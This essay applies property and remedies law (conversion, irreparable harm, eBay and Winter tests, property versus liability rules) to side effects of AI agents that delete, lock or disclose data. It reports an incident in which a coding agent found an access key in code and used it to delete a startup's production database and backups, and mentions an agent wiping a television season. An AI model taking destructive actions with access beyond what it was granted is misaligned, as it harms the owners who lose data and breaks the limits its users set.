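The Act doesn't say which things qualify, and it doesn't extend conversion to them. The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* describes a "third" category of property for crypto-tokens and potentially other assets. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2026) lists exclusive control and rivalrousness (one person's use gets in the way of another's) among the traditional marks of property in English law. A bitcoin has both, because an owner who spends it no longer has it, but lecture notes have neither once a second person has a copy. The Act therefore probably does little for someone whose files an agent has deleted.

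### Deleting, and failing to check

Judge Kozinski also wrote that if electronic records didn't count as documents, burning down a company's file room would be conversion but hacking into its computer and deleting its data would not, and that this was not the law in California. Nobody had deleted Kremen's data, so this was not a ruling on deleted files. But Kozinski described a 1941 California case in which someone had destroyed some of the index cards that held a customer list, and the court awarded damages for the lost information as well as for the cards.

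Suppose two agents each delete a folder to free up disk space, and both folders turn out to have been the only copies. The first agent looked for backups, found none, and deleted the folder anyway, while the second never looked. Under Newman and Smith's proposal, only the person answerable for the first agent would be liable for conversion, because only that agent knew it was deleting the only copy. A designer who used this rule to set penalties would be training agents not to look for backups.

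Other legal rules would cover some of these cases. In several areas of law, American courts treat people who suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it as if they knew it. That would cover an agent that suspected the folder was unique and avoided checking, but not one that never considered the question. The owner could also sue for negligence, which depends on what a reasonable person would have checked. Negligence fits this kind of mistake better, but American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, and they may treat lost data as a purely financial loss.

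Kozinski was much stricter with Network Solutions. He thought a jury could find the registrar careless for not contacting Kremen, but he didn't think its liability depended on carelessness: "Negligent or not, it was Network Solutions that gave away Kremen's property." Since Kremen had done nothing, he thought it fair for the company to bear the loss and try to recover it from Cohen.

That reasoning doesn't transfer directly to files. Network Solutions knew that its registry had one entry for sex.com and that changing it would cut off whoever held the domain. The buyer of a second-hand laptop doesn't know whether the files on its disk are the only copies, and it would be harsh to make the buyer pay for erasing somebody's only copy of a novel.

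Unlike the buyer of the laptop, an agent working on someone else's live system can usually see that the folder is on a computer belonging to another person who is still using it. Newman and Smith want property duties to rest on readily observable facts like this one. They also see a fairly good case for treating unauthorised remote access to a computer as a trespass to it, but they find it unclear whether the owner could then recover the value of the deleted data if the drive still works. *Hamidi* leaves the same difficulty, because the test in that case is damage to the computer system, and a computer may run perfectly well after somebody's only copy of a novel has been deleted from it.

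A sensible rule would depend on whose storage holds the files. People could delete files from their own devices without checking first, unless they knew that someone else depended on those files. Anyone deleting files from another person's storage would have to check first or pay for what was lost. This rule has a further advantage for AI agents, because reviewers can normally tell from the log whether an agent looked for a backup, but may not be able to tell what it "knew".

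Checking also takes an agent little time. Suppose a folder would take 40 hours to recreate and looking for a backup takes a minute. If the agent would keep the folder when it found no backup, the check is worth making whenever the chance that the folder is the only copy exceeds 1 in 2,400, or about 0.04%. Few agents could justifiably put the chance below that without looking. An agent can often avoid having to check by moving the folder to a holding area for a month, but this doesn't work if the user wants the space back today or wants the contents gone for privacy.

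### What it takes to put a file back

*Can You Undo It?*, published in November 2026, takes the cautious side on checking. In its classification of agents' actions, a saved copy makes an action count as restorable only if the system has confirmed the copy before the agent acts. Exact restoration also requires more than a copy. The researchers set three conditions:

- There is a complete record of the earlier state, such as a version history or a copy made beforehand.
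- The one acting already has the power to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A backup that only the user can open would fail the second condition if the agent has to ask for it. The scheme has five classes. The researchers drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can call, from 20 software packages.

| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
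| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Act, then tell the user | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
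| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit permission | 115 |

R3 also covers changes to access and passwords, so locking someone out is in a higher class than an edit the agent can exactly reverse, even if both take one step to undo. This corrects one weakness of the reachability measures. An agent must treat any tool it doesn't recognise as R4.

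Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 are in R4. This share, like the reversibility ratio, doesn't account for how often agents call each tool. The labels are also drafts, which the researchers wrote and audited with AI's help.

One of the researchers then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. The ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. For 139 tools, the reviewer approved AI-proposed ratings in batches, so this was not an independent test, but the disagreements are still informative. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry labels R1, but the reviewer gave only two tools in the whole sample that rating. The disagreements arose partly from different assumptions about whether outsiders might have seen the change and who could reverse it, which are the second and third conditions. Few actions are exactly restorable if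 one takes those conditions seriously.

The researchers also tested what happens when someone else works on a file between an agent's mistake and its repair. An agent edited a text file, and in some runs a colleague then made a legitimate change. They tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit, each on four versions of the file, and the results were the same for all four versions.

| What the colleague did | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the changes |
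| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Edited a different paragraph | Colleague's work erased | No action taken | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| Edited the same line | Colleague's work erased | No action taken | No action taken |

Restoring the saved copy returned the file to its original state, as intended, but it also deleted the colleague's new paragraph, which had nothing to do with the agent's mistake. The starting state was the wrong baseline, as it was for the sushi on the conveyor belt, because the user wants the file as it would have been if the agent had never touched it. That version includes the colleague's paragraph. Merging the changes approximates it, but when two edits overlap, somebody has to decide what the file should say.

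A similar mistake occurred in a database when an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the agent's undo command deleted the table along with the row. The database then looked just as it had before the agent started, so a check against that starting state would have passed. In Git, which programmers use to record versions of their work, a standard undo command removed the latest entry, which was a colleague's, and left the agent's own entry in place.

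A command's label can mislead even when nobody else is involved. In a test that closed and reopened browser tabs containing unsaved text, Chromium and Firefox restored text typed into a plain box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored unsaved text from a rich-text editor.

### Why a backup can't undo a disclosure

Suppose an agent emails a patient's medical records to the wrong address. The patient and the clinic still have every file, but someone else now controls a copy too. Restoring from a backup would not help, because backups only replace missing files.

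Owners want to be able to use their data, which deletion and locking prevent, and they sometimes want to keep it from other people. Extra copies protect the data against deletion but make it easier to leak, so a clinic with ten backups has to guard all of them. Newman and Smith treat secrecy as a separate interest and leave it to privacy law and intellectual property law.

This division is a problem for anyone who grades side effects by conversion and trespass alone. Under a rule based on denial of access, emailing the records to a stranger would not count as an interference, while locking the patient out for a month might. The court in *Hamidi* noted that people harmed by the contents of an email may have other claims, such as for defamation or for publishing private facts. An agent's designer would have to consult those areas of law too. The reachability measures also miss the harm of disclosure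 unless the description of the world includes who knows what.

*Can You Undo It?* puts every intended delivery of content to outsiders in class R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. Users can't assign a lower class while the action remains a disclosure. If a change merely triggers an automatic notification, the scheme classifies the change and ignores the notification. The researchers acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

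The strict rule is sensible as a reason to stop and ask, but it groups together very different losses. If an agent reveals a password, the owner can make it useless by changing it. A company can also replace a leaked credit card number, but a patient's leaked diagnosis can't be replaced. An agent choosing between two disclosures would need to know whether the owner could make the information useless, and the R4 label doesn't include that.

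### Backups that the same agent can reach

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database that PocketOS, a startup, ran on from day to day, along with its backups. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that during a routine task, the agent found an access key in the code it was scanning and used it to reach the database.

The summary of Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, wrongly describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic. Cursor is a coding tool made by Anysphere, and Smith describes the agent as running in Cursor on Claude Opus, an Anthropic model. The distinction matters for prevention because Anthropic trains the model, but the maker of the tool can decide which commands run without confirmation, and the customer can decide what a key found in its code can delete.

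PocketOS had backups, so an agent that checked only whether backups existed would have been reassured. It also needed to check whether one mistake could destroy both the data and the backups. Suppose each of two copies has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year. If the causes are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If one key can delete both, and an agent misusing that key is the main danger, the chance is close to 1 in 100. A folder that synchronises automatically across three laptops has a similar weakness, because deleting a file on one normally deletes it on the other two.

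Whether PocketOS could recover therefore depended on whether anyone, such as the company that hosted the database, had a copy that the key could not reach. Recovery would still have needed outside help, which would put the deletion in R3 at best. Under Newman and Smith's test, an agent that deletes a database and then its backups, understanding what the backups are, comes close to deleting what it knows is the only copy. If the agent thought it was clearing out a test system, their proposal would not make anyone liable for conversion, even if the agent could easily have found out that it was wrong.

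The television season that an agent reportedly wiped weeks before release might be replaceable in the way that Baude's notes would have been. An edit consists largely of decisions about which shots to use and how long to hold them, and the editors could make those decisions again if the camera footage survived on another system. But that would take them months, too long to meet the release date. A backup that took two months to locate and restore would also have been little help in meeting that date.

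## When the law calls harm irreparable

An owner who learns that someone is about to wipe the only copy of a file will want a court to prevent it rather than award money afterwards. American courts can do this by issuing an injunction, but under the traditional rule they do so only if damages would be an inadequate remedy. Rendleman notes in *The Inadequate Remedy at Law Prerequisite for an Injunction* that American courts had been repeating this rule for a century and a half.

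The rule comes from a division between English courts. The common-law courts mostly awarded money, while the Court of Chancery could order people to do things or to stop doing them. Chancery was supposed to step in only where the common-law remedy was inadequate. Most American states have merged the two systems, but lawyers still call damages a legal remedy and an injunction an equitable one. A plaintiff who wants an injunction still has to explain why money wouldn't be enough. Lawyers usually call harm that meets this requirement "irreparable."

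### Before the trial and after it

A court can issue a permanent injunction after the plaintiff wins, or a preliminary injunction that lasts until the trial. The Supreme Court has set a four-factor test for each.

The test for permanent injunctions comes from *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange* (2006). A jury had found that eBay infringed a patent belonging to MercExchange. The trial judge refused an injunction, partly because MercExchange was willing to license its patents and didn't use them commercially. The appeals court reversed, applying its general rule that courts grant an injunction after finding infringement unless the circumstances are exceptional. The Supreme Court rejected both approaches as too categorical and sent the case back without deciding whether MercExchange should get an injunction.

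Chief Justice Roberts set out the test for preliminary injunctions in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). The Navy was training with sonar off southern California, and environmental groups argued that it should have prepared a full environmental impact statement first. Among other things, the lower courts ordered the Navy to shut down the sonar whenever anyone spotted a marine mammal within 2,200 yards, instead of the Navy's own limit of 200 yards.

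| | *eBay*: after the plaintiff has won | *Winter*: before the trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claim | Already proved | The plaintiff is likely to win |
| The harm | The plaintiff has suffered an irreparable injury | The plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order |
| Money | Damages are inadequate | No separate factor |
| The parties | The balance of hardships justifies an order | The balance of equities favours the plaintiff |
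| Everyone else | An order would not harm the public interest | An order is in the public interest |

The appeals court in *Winter* had ruled that a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough if the plaintiffs had a strong case. Roberts held that the harm must be likely. Justice Ginsburg dissented and preferred a sliding scale, on which a very strong claim could make up for a lower chance of harm.

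The Navy won mainly on the other factors. The appeals court had concluded from the Navy's own figures that the exercises would cause 564 physical injuries to marine mammals and 170,000 disturbances of their behaviour. Roberts replied that even if this harm was irreparable, the need for a properly trained fleet plainly outweighed it. So a court can find harm irreparable and still decline to prevent it. Roberts also described the harm as a setback to people who watch, study and photograph the animals. A hearing loss that none of these people noticed would matter to the whale but would be hard to fit into that description.

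### Grain, money and land

Suppose a warehouse is about to burn ten tonnes of a farmer's wheat by mistake. Nobody can restore burnt wheat, but if it is ordinary wheat and others are selling the same grade, the farmer can use the damages to buy ten more tonnes. The loss would be irreversible but probably not irreparable. It would probably be irreparable if the wheat was seed from a strain that only this farmer had kept, or if a shortage meant that nobody had any to sell.

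Conversely, the law can treat a financial loss as irreparable, even though money is easy to give back. In 1985 Hospital Products, a small maker of surgical staplers, told dealers that American Hospital Supply was no longer its distributor, although American Hospital Supply had just confirmed that their contract was renewed. The distributor held between $10 million and almost $30 million of unsold staplers, which dealers might now hesitate to buy. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, Judge Posner (1986) wrote that this loss was irreparable mainly because Hospital Products was insolvent. A court could have awarded damages, but the distributor would have had to seek payment alongside the company's other creditors, who usually recover little in a bankruptcy.

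Whether a loss counts as irreparable can thus depend on how rich the company that caused it is, which makes the legal label a poor guide to how serious an interference is. *Irreparable Benefits* makes a similar point about bankruptcy, which courts widely treat as irreparable harm even though some amount of cash would usually fully compensate the owners.

Courts also call a loss irreparable if it would be hard to measure. Posner thought this was a weaker reason, since a court that has to guess is as likely to award too much as too little. The plaintiff bears a risk, which people dislike, but doesn't lose on average. *Is Harm Ever Irreparable?* goes further and argues that economists can now estimate most losses in business disputes with reasonable confidence.

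Both arguments are about commerce, and they work less well for family films or a dog. The Alaska court excluded evidence of sentimental value, and the Texas court limited a dog's owners to its economic value. Both approaches leave out part of the loss every time, so the errors don't even out over many cases. For things that people treasure, difficulty of measurement is a better reason for an injunction than Posner suggests.

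Courts have traditionally applied a special rule to land because they treat every plot as unique. If a seller backs out of a contract to sell a house, the buyer can normally get an order requiring the sale without proving that no other house would do. This saves the court from inquiring into why the buyer wanted that one. The presumption is reasonable for a farm that has been in the family for generations, but poor for an investor buying one of 200 identical flats. An owner can also usually get an order to stop a neighbour from repeatedly crossing a field, even if the crossings do no damage.

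According to the law firm Snell & Wilmer (2019), a Colorado appeals court decided that a landowner can get a permanent injunction enforcing an easement, such as a right of way over a neighbour's land, without showing irreparable harm. Courts don't presume irreparable harm for most movable property, such as a bicycle, and usually ask whether the owner could buy another like it.

### Whether the rule decides cases

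In *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule*, Douglas Laycock surveyed more than 1,400 cases and concluded that the rule almost never affects their results. Judges who refuse injunctions often say that damages are adequate, but Laycock argues that their real reasons concern the interests of the defendant or the legal system. For example, an order might harm the defendant far more than it would help the plaintiff, or might require a judge to supervise a building site for years.

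This is to be expected, because someone who could easily replace a thing has little reason to fight for a court order instead of taking the money. The people who seek an order therefore tend to be those who can't replace the thing and can show that money is inadequate. Rendleman's version of the standard, under which damages are inadequate if they are less "efficient, speedy and practical" than an order, also gives a willing judge wide discretion to grant one.

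Laycock and Richard Hasen later led the work on the remedies volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2026). The institute lists one section on replaceability and the difficulty of measuring damages, and others on defendants who may be unable to pay, undue hardship to the defendant, the burden on the court and the plaintiff's delay. These headings are more useful for grading side effects than the single word "irreparable", because they separate facts about the thing harmed from facts about the people involved and the court.

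*eBay* made Laycock's thesis harder to defend, at least in federal courts. *The Supreme Court and the New Equity* (2015) counts eleven Supreme Court cases, over about 15 years, that entrenched the requirement that legal remedies be inadequate. In *The Incoherent Law of Environmental Injunctions*, Boudreaux (2025) criticizes *eBay* for making irreparable injury a separate factor from the old question of whether money would be an adequate remedy, and for confusing preliminary injunctions with permanent ones. Courts then struggled to interpret the extra factor.

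The confusion is older than *eBay*. In 1984, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, admitted that it usually required irreparable harm *or* an inadequate legal remedy, but had sometimes required both.

*eBay* seems to have changed outcomes most in patent cases. The GMU Center for Intellectual Property x Innovation Policy's *The Importance of Injunctive Relief and the RESTORE Patent Rights Act* (2024), which favours making injunctions easier to get, says that *eBay* reduced them for every type of patent owner. Samuelson's *Withholding Injunctions in Copyright Cases* says that courts routinely granted copyright injunctions before 2006 and that commentators saw little change in the first several years afterwards. Eric Brooks's 2023 essay on preliminary remedies reports that *eBay* has changed few outcomes outside patent law and that state courts have mostly ignored it. State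 courts hear most disputes over furniture and cars, so Laycock's account probably still describes those disputes fairly well.

In *eBay*, some justices worried about how court orders affect bargaining over patents. Justice Kennedy noted that some firms own patents mainly to collect fees. If a patent covers one small component of a product, the patent owner can threaten to seek an order that stops sales of the whole product, and so demand far more than the component is worth. This reason for refusing an order is unrelated to how well money would repair the harm, but it bears on whether to prohibit a taking or charge for it.

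### Deciding before anyone knows who is right

Laycock's argument concerns final injunctions. Before a trial, irreparability has real work to do, because the judge may be wrong about who is in the right and some mistakes can be put right later with money. John Leubsdorf argued in 1978 that the judge should try to minimise the irreparable harm that such mistakes cause. In *American Hospital Supply*, Posner turned this into a formula. The court should grant a preliminary injunction if

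P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff would win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the court wrongly refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court wrongly grants it. Each side of the formula multiplies the chance of one kind of mistake by the irreparable harm it would cause. Harm to outsiders counts toward Hp if wrongly refusing the order would cause it, and toward Hd if wrongly granting the order would.

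Suppose a storage company plans to sell a customer's furniture tomorrow, claiming that unpaid bills give it the right to. The customer says the bills were paid. The judge thinks the customer has a 60% chance of being right. If the sale goes ahead and the customer was right, the customer loses 100, but the company could later repay 90, the value of the furniture. The other 10 is trouble and upset that no court will compensate. If the judge stops the sale and the company was right, the company loses a buyer and 40 it can never recover.

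| What the judge counts | Cost of wrongly refusing | Cost of wrongly granting | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All harm | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 | Stop the sale |
| Irreparable harm only | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 | Let it go ahead |

The customer is more likely than not to be right and has more at stake, but loses under the formula because a later payment could correct most of the harm from wrongly denying the order, while nothing could correct the harm from wrongly granting it. To get the order, the customer would need a chance of winning above 80%. If the judge counted all harm rather than only irreparable harm, a 29% chance would be enough.

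This result depends heavily on whether the company would pay. If there is only a 50% chance that the customer could collect the 90, the irreparable part of the loss rises on average from 10 to 55. The left side of the formula then rises from 6 to 33, so the judge should stop the sale. With these figures, the answer changes once the chance of payment falls below about 81%. An AI agent that discounts a loss because "money can fix it" should also be able to name someone who can and would pay. If the agent's user would refuse to pay and the owner would not sue, the loss is irreparable in practice, even if the property is ordinary.

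A plaintiff who gets a preliminary injunction in federal court normally has to post a bond that the defendant can collect from if the order turns out to have been a mistake. American Hospital Supply posted $5 million. A bond makes some of the defendant's harm reparable, which reduces Hd. Posner's court upheld the injunction because the distributor had a strong case and faced a substantial loss that it probably couldn't recover.

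### Objections to the formula

Judge Swygert, dissenting in *American Hospital Supply*, pointed out that the majority never put a number on any variable in its own formula. He didn't think anyone could, and feared that the algebra would crowd out the discretion judges need. Posner had already conceded that the factors usually can't be quantified. He offered the formula as a summary of the existing test, meant to show how its parts relate. It does that well because, unlike the four factors alone, it shows that a weak claim can justify an order if the plaintiff's potential harm is large enough relative to the defendant's, and how large it must be.

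A more damaging objection is that compensation doesn't undo a loss. Brooks describes an argument by Ofer Grosskopf and Barak Medina that paying the victim usually only moves the cost to someone else. In the furniture example, if the company plans to sell the furniture, the buyer will get a sofa and the company will get the price, so much of the customer's loss of 90 will be somebody else's gain. If the company plans to burn the furniture to clear the space, nobody will have the sofa, and compensating the customer will only move the loss of 90 to the company.

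Leubsdorf and Posner's formula would give the same result for the sale and the fire. Grosskopf and Medina would count the whole loss from the fire, which gives 60 against 16, enough to stop it. They seem right, and this matters for agents because an agent that counted any compensable loss as zero would have no reason to prefer moving a stranger's furniture to burning it, as long as its user had good insurance.

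Brooks's own, more radical objection is that the substantive law has already weighed the harms, so a judge who weighs them again before trial counts them twice. After a trial, a judge who thinks the plaintiff has a slightly better legal case rules for the plaintiff, even if the defendant would benefit more from winning. Suppose two people claim the same farm, and one of them loves it because it belonged to an uncle. Under property law, that attachment has no bearing on who owns the farm. If a judge gives it weight before the trial, the parties live for a year or two under a rule that nobody enacted.

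*Comanche Nation v. United States* is one of Brooks's examples. The Comanche Nation asked a federal court to block another tribe's casino, claiming it was on land where the Comanche controlled gaming. The dispute depended on a treaty and some regulations. The court said these questions deserved more deliberate consideration later, and granted the order because it thought the risk of crime and loss of regulatory authority outweighed the lost gambling income. The case settled before the treaty question was resolved.

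Brooks would keep only one consideration besides the merits, which is how much each choice fixes before the court can reconsider it. Let A be granting the order and B refusing it, and let p be the chance that A turns out to be right. Ω_A and Ω_B are the shares of each choice's effects that nobody will be able to reverse by the time of the final decision. The court should choose A if

p × Ω_B > (1 − p) × Ω_A

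Brooks illustrates this with a prisoner who asks for a stay of execution based on a new legal argument. The judge thinks the argument has a 40% chance of succeeding once both sides have developed it. Refusing the stay makes all the effects irreversible at once, so Ω_B is 100%. Granting it for a year means some prison expenses for the government and a small risk of escape, which Brooks puts at 5% of the effects. Brooks compares the two options without estimating how bad an execution is. Refusing comes to 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 and granting to 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, so the judge should grant the stay even though the prisoner will probably lose.

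If both choices would make the same share of their effects permanent, the Ωs cancel and the judge should favor the side with the stronger legal case. Brooks's example is Yogi, a 575-pound black bear whose owner kept him at home against the wishes of a homeowners' association. Each month of wrongly letting the bear stay would use up about the same share of what was at stake as a month of wrongly making him live elsewhere, so neither choice was more reversible.

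This is an attractive theory for judges, who have a duty to apply law that other people made, but it is less suitable as a rule for agents. Brooks assumes that getting the law wrong in one direction is exactly as bad as getting it wrong in the other, and property law gives the owner of a sack of grain much the same title as the owner of a box of family letters. Burning either makes 100% of the effects permanent, so an agent that looked only at the percentage would be as careful with the grain as with the letters. Brooks admits that even a judge has to make a value judgment about which effects are important when averaging them into a single percentage.

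Part of the objection does apply to AI agents. An agent that isn't sure whether a folder belongs to its user shouldn't treat the user's greater need for the disk space as evidence of ownership. It should estimate how likely it is to have permission separately from how much harm would follow if it doesn't.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Brooks wants courts to protect *option value*, the value of being able to choose later, when one knows more. The idea comes from economics, where in 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land now or leave it for now. Development is permanent, but land left wild can still be developed next year. A planner who compares only the average benefits of development and preservation will develop too readily, because the comparison ignores what the planner could learn by waiting. Another economist, Henry, published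 a similar result the same year, and neither result requires the planner to dislike risk.

The same reasoning applies to an agent clearing out old files. Suppose deleting a folder brings a benefit of 10, but there is a 5% chance that someone needs the files, in which case losing them does a harm of 100. The agent can ask around first, which reliably reveals whether anyone needs them, but the time and interruption count as a harm of 2.

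| What the agent does | Nobody needs the files (95%) | Someone needs them (5%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes now | 10 | 10 − 100 = −90 | 5 |
| Asks first, and deletes if nobody objects | 10 − 2 = 8 | −2 | 7.5 |
| Leaves the folder alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the folder at once is better than leaving it alone, and would be right 19 times out of 20. Asking first is better still, because it gets almost all the benefit and avoids deleting files that somebody needs. The answer is worth 4.5 before subtracting the burden of asking, which is the 5% chance that somebody needs the files multiplied by the loss of 90 that the agent would avoid. If the burden of asking is 2, asking is the best choice in this example when the chance of need is between about 2.2% and 80%. Above 80%, the agent should leave the folder alone without asking.

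People may answer incorrectly, as when a colleague says "go ahead" without looking. If asking catches only half the cases in which someone needs the files, it is worth 5.25 on average, slightly more than deleting now. If it catches less than about 44% of them, deleting now is better. A pause has option value only if someone could learn something relevant before the choice is made.

Moving the files to a holding area can be better than asking. Suppose that anyone who missed them would notice in time and could restore them with a loss of 1. If the benefit of 10 comes from having a tidy workspace, moving the files is worth an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1 = 9.45, and asking first would only add a nuisance. If the benefit comes from freeing disk space, the holding area delays it. If the delay halves the benefit, the average drops to 4.7, and the agent should ask instead.

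A court applying *Winter* would be unlikely to stop this deletion, because a 5% chance of harm is not "likely". The agent should still take that chance into account. It makes sense for courts to demand a substantial chance of harm, because pausing an action by injunction requires lawyers and a hearing, but an agent can often get the same pause by sending a message. If designers copied the *Winter* threshold, their agents would delete the folder without asking and lose 2.5 on average each time. Ginsburg's sliding scale is closer to what an agent needs, though it varies the required chance of harm with the strength of the claim rather than the size of the loss.

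Option value also leaves out part of what people usually mean by "irreversible". Suppose the agent already knows that a folder contains the only recordings of a user's late father, and that the family treasures them. It would learn nothing by waiting, so the option value of keeping them is roughly zero, yet deleting them would be a grave loss. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has written about irreversibility in environmental law, separates the loss of future choices from the loss of irreplaceable things. Brooks draws much the same line, and argues that before a trial courts should consider only the loss of choices, because the substantive law already accounts for the other kind of loss. An agent has to consider both, since a 5% chance of losing the recordings is worse than a 5% chance of losing a spreadsheet that someone could retype.

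### When waiting is the irreversible choice

One objection is that doing nothing closes options too, as Sunstein argues about environmental precautions. A country may lose species if it builds power stations, but if it delays, it commits money and years to the alternative that it can't get back. In *Winter*, the Navy argued that sailors who missed realistic training might be unprepared for an enemy submarine. The appeals court had suggested that the Navy could return and ask for a change if the restrictions did prevent training, but Roberts answered that by then it might be too late.

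In *American Hospital Supply*, the court meant to keep the distributor's contract in force while the parties prepared for trial. According to Swygert's dissent, Hospital Products dismissed its employees after the trial judge issued a temporary order on June 19, 1985, and a receiver took over on June 25. Posner's majority was very sceptical that the later injunction had caused the bankruptcy, because Hospital Products had never asked the trial judge to lift it. But if Swygert was right, an order meant to preserve the situation helped put Hospital Products out of business, and a trial a year later could not have undone that.

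Most side-effect penalties make this mistake easy because they use inaction as the baseline, so they don't penalize doing nothing. To compare the choices fairly, an agent has to count what would be lost while it waits. In the file example, suppose an answer won't come until tomorrow, and there is a 30% chance that the disk fills up tonight. If it does, a shop's website will permanently lose orders worth 50. Waiting therefore adds an expected loss of 0.3 × 50 = 15, which lowers the value of asking first from 7.5 to −7.5, while deleting at once is still worth 5. The agent should accept a delay only if the expected loss from it is less than 2.5, which is how much more asking was worth than deleting before the delay was counted.

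Before accepting that conclusion, the agent should look for another way to keep the disk from filling up overnight, because an urgent problem doesn't always need a destructive solution right away. It could copy the folder to a different disk, compress some logs or delete a cache that the system will rebuild. Any of these might prevent the overflow and leave the decision about the files for later.

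Sometimes an agent can undo its action but not the harm caused by waiting. Suppose a building-management agent detects water pouring through a ceiling from a flat whose owner doesn't answer the phone. Closing the valve interferes with the owner's water supply, but anyone can reopen it in a few seconds. Each minute of waiting lets the water soak more plaster and perhaps a neighbour's photographs. The agent should close the valve and keep trying to reach the owner. If it could stop the water only by cutting a pipe, it would have to weigh the repair bill against a flooded flat, and it should probably still cut the pipe.

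In other cases, both choices are final. Brooks's example is a group that wants to protest against a foreign leader visiting next week and asks a court to stop the police from breaking up the protest. If the court wrongly refuses, the leader will have gone home before the trial, and if it wrongly grants the order, the protest will already have happened. Neither ruling keeps the other option open, so Brooks thinks the judge should decide the legal question as well as possible in the time available. An agent whose choices to act or wait are both irreversible likewise has to compare the losses directly.

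## Asking first or paying afterwards

When a court awards damages instead of an injunction, the defendant can continue the harmful activity by paying for the harm. New York's highest court allowed this in *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970). A cement plant near Albany was damaging its neighbours' land with dirt, smoke and vibration. Under earlier New York decisions, the neighbours could have had the plant closed even if this hurt the company far more than the pollution hurt them. But the plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, while the trial judge put the permanent damage to the neighbours' land at $185,000. The court issued an injunction that would end once the company paid permanent damages, a single sum for past and future harm.

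Judge Jasen dissented because he thought the court was licensing a continuing wrong for a fee. He expected that once the company had paid, it would have no reason to look for a cleaner process. The neighbours had never agreed to sell the right to put dust on their land, and the ruling meant the company didn't need their consent.

### Three kinds of protection

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, supplied the terms that American lawyers now use for this choice. They call whatever the law lets a person have or keep an entitlement, whether it is a bicycle or freedom from a neighbour's smoke. The law can protect an entitlement with any of these rules:

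- A *property rule* lets others take it only if the holder agrees, at a price the holder accepts.
- A *liability rule* lets others take or destroy it without agreement if they pay a price set by a court or another public body.
- An *inalienability rule* forbids a transfer even if both sides want it.

The same house can have all of these protections. A private buyer needs the owner's agreement, the government can take the house for a road if it pays compensation, and the law may refuse to recognise a sale that the owner agreed to while drunk. In *Boomer*, the neighbours were entitled to be free from the dust, but the ruling protected them only with a liability rule.

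Under a property rule, no official has to know what a thing is worth. An owner who loves an ordinary house can turn down the market price and keep it. But bargaining is sometimes so difficult that a good exchange never happens. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town of 100,000 people who would pay an average of $100 each for a park, or $10 million in all. The land belongs to 1,000 owners who each value their plot at $8,000. The park is worth $2 million more than the land, but the town needs every plot, so each owner has a reason to hold out for a share of the $2 million. If enough of them do, the town can't afford the park. Residents also have a reason to understate what the park is worth to them and let others pay.

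A liability rule removes both problems because officials set the prices and the taxes, but they will make mistakes. If an owner says a plot is worth $12,000 to them when neighbours sold identical ones for $10,000, officials can't tell whether the owner is attached to the plot or bluffing. For accidents, bargaining is nearly impossible, because a driver would have to buy from every pedestrian the right to injure them before setting out.

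The reasons for inalienability mostly concern harm to outsiders. Someone who sells land to a polluter harms neighbours who may be too numerous to bargain with. Other harms are hard to price, such as the distress people feel when someone sells a kidney or sells themselves into slavery. Lawmakers may also want to protect people from their own bad decisions, but Calabresi and Melamed warn that this reason can be a pretext for making one group richer at another's expense.

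An owner's permission is not always enough for an AI agent. A company owns its old emails, but under American law it may not destroy them once it knows they are evidence in a lawsuit. An agent that deleted them on the company's instructions would be helping it break the law.

### Why a taker can't simply pay

The law sets the penalty for robbery above the value of what the robber took, partly to make up for the many robbers who escape. But Calabresi and Melamed would want a higher penalty even if the police caught every robber. A court can only estimate what the thing was worth to its owner, so a robber's willingness to pay that amount doesn't show that he values the thing more. And if robbers could take anything at the court's price, every property rule would become a liability rule. To prevent this, the law adds what Calabresi and Melamed call an "undefinable kicker" to the penalty.

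The law treats a driver who causes an accident differently from a robber because the driver didn't know beforehand whom the car would hit, while the robber knew whose property he was going to take and could have made an offer. An agent about to delete a particular colleague's folder may mean well, but like the robber, it knows whom it will affect and could ask first.

*Property Rules Versus Liability Rules* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1996) explains why the law usually protects people from pollution and accidents with liability rules, but protects their possessions with property rules. One argument is that a thing worth a lot to its owner is usually worth a lot to a taker too, while a court may know only the average value of such things.

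Suppose half the bicycles in a town are worth $100 to their owners and half are worth $500. A court can't tell them apart afterwards, so it awards $300 for any bicycle taken. If a taker gets 90% as much value from a bicycle as its owner does, he will take only the $500 bicycles, which are worth $450 to him. Their owners each lose $200 even after the payment, and each taking wastes $50 because the bicycle has gone to someone who values it less.

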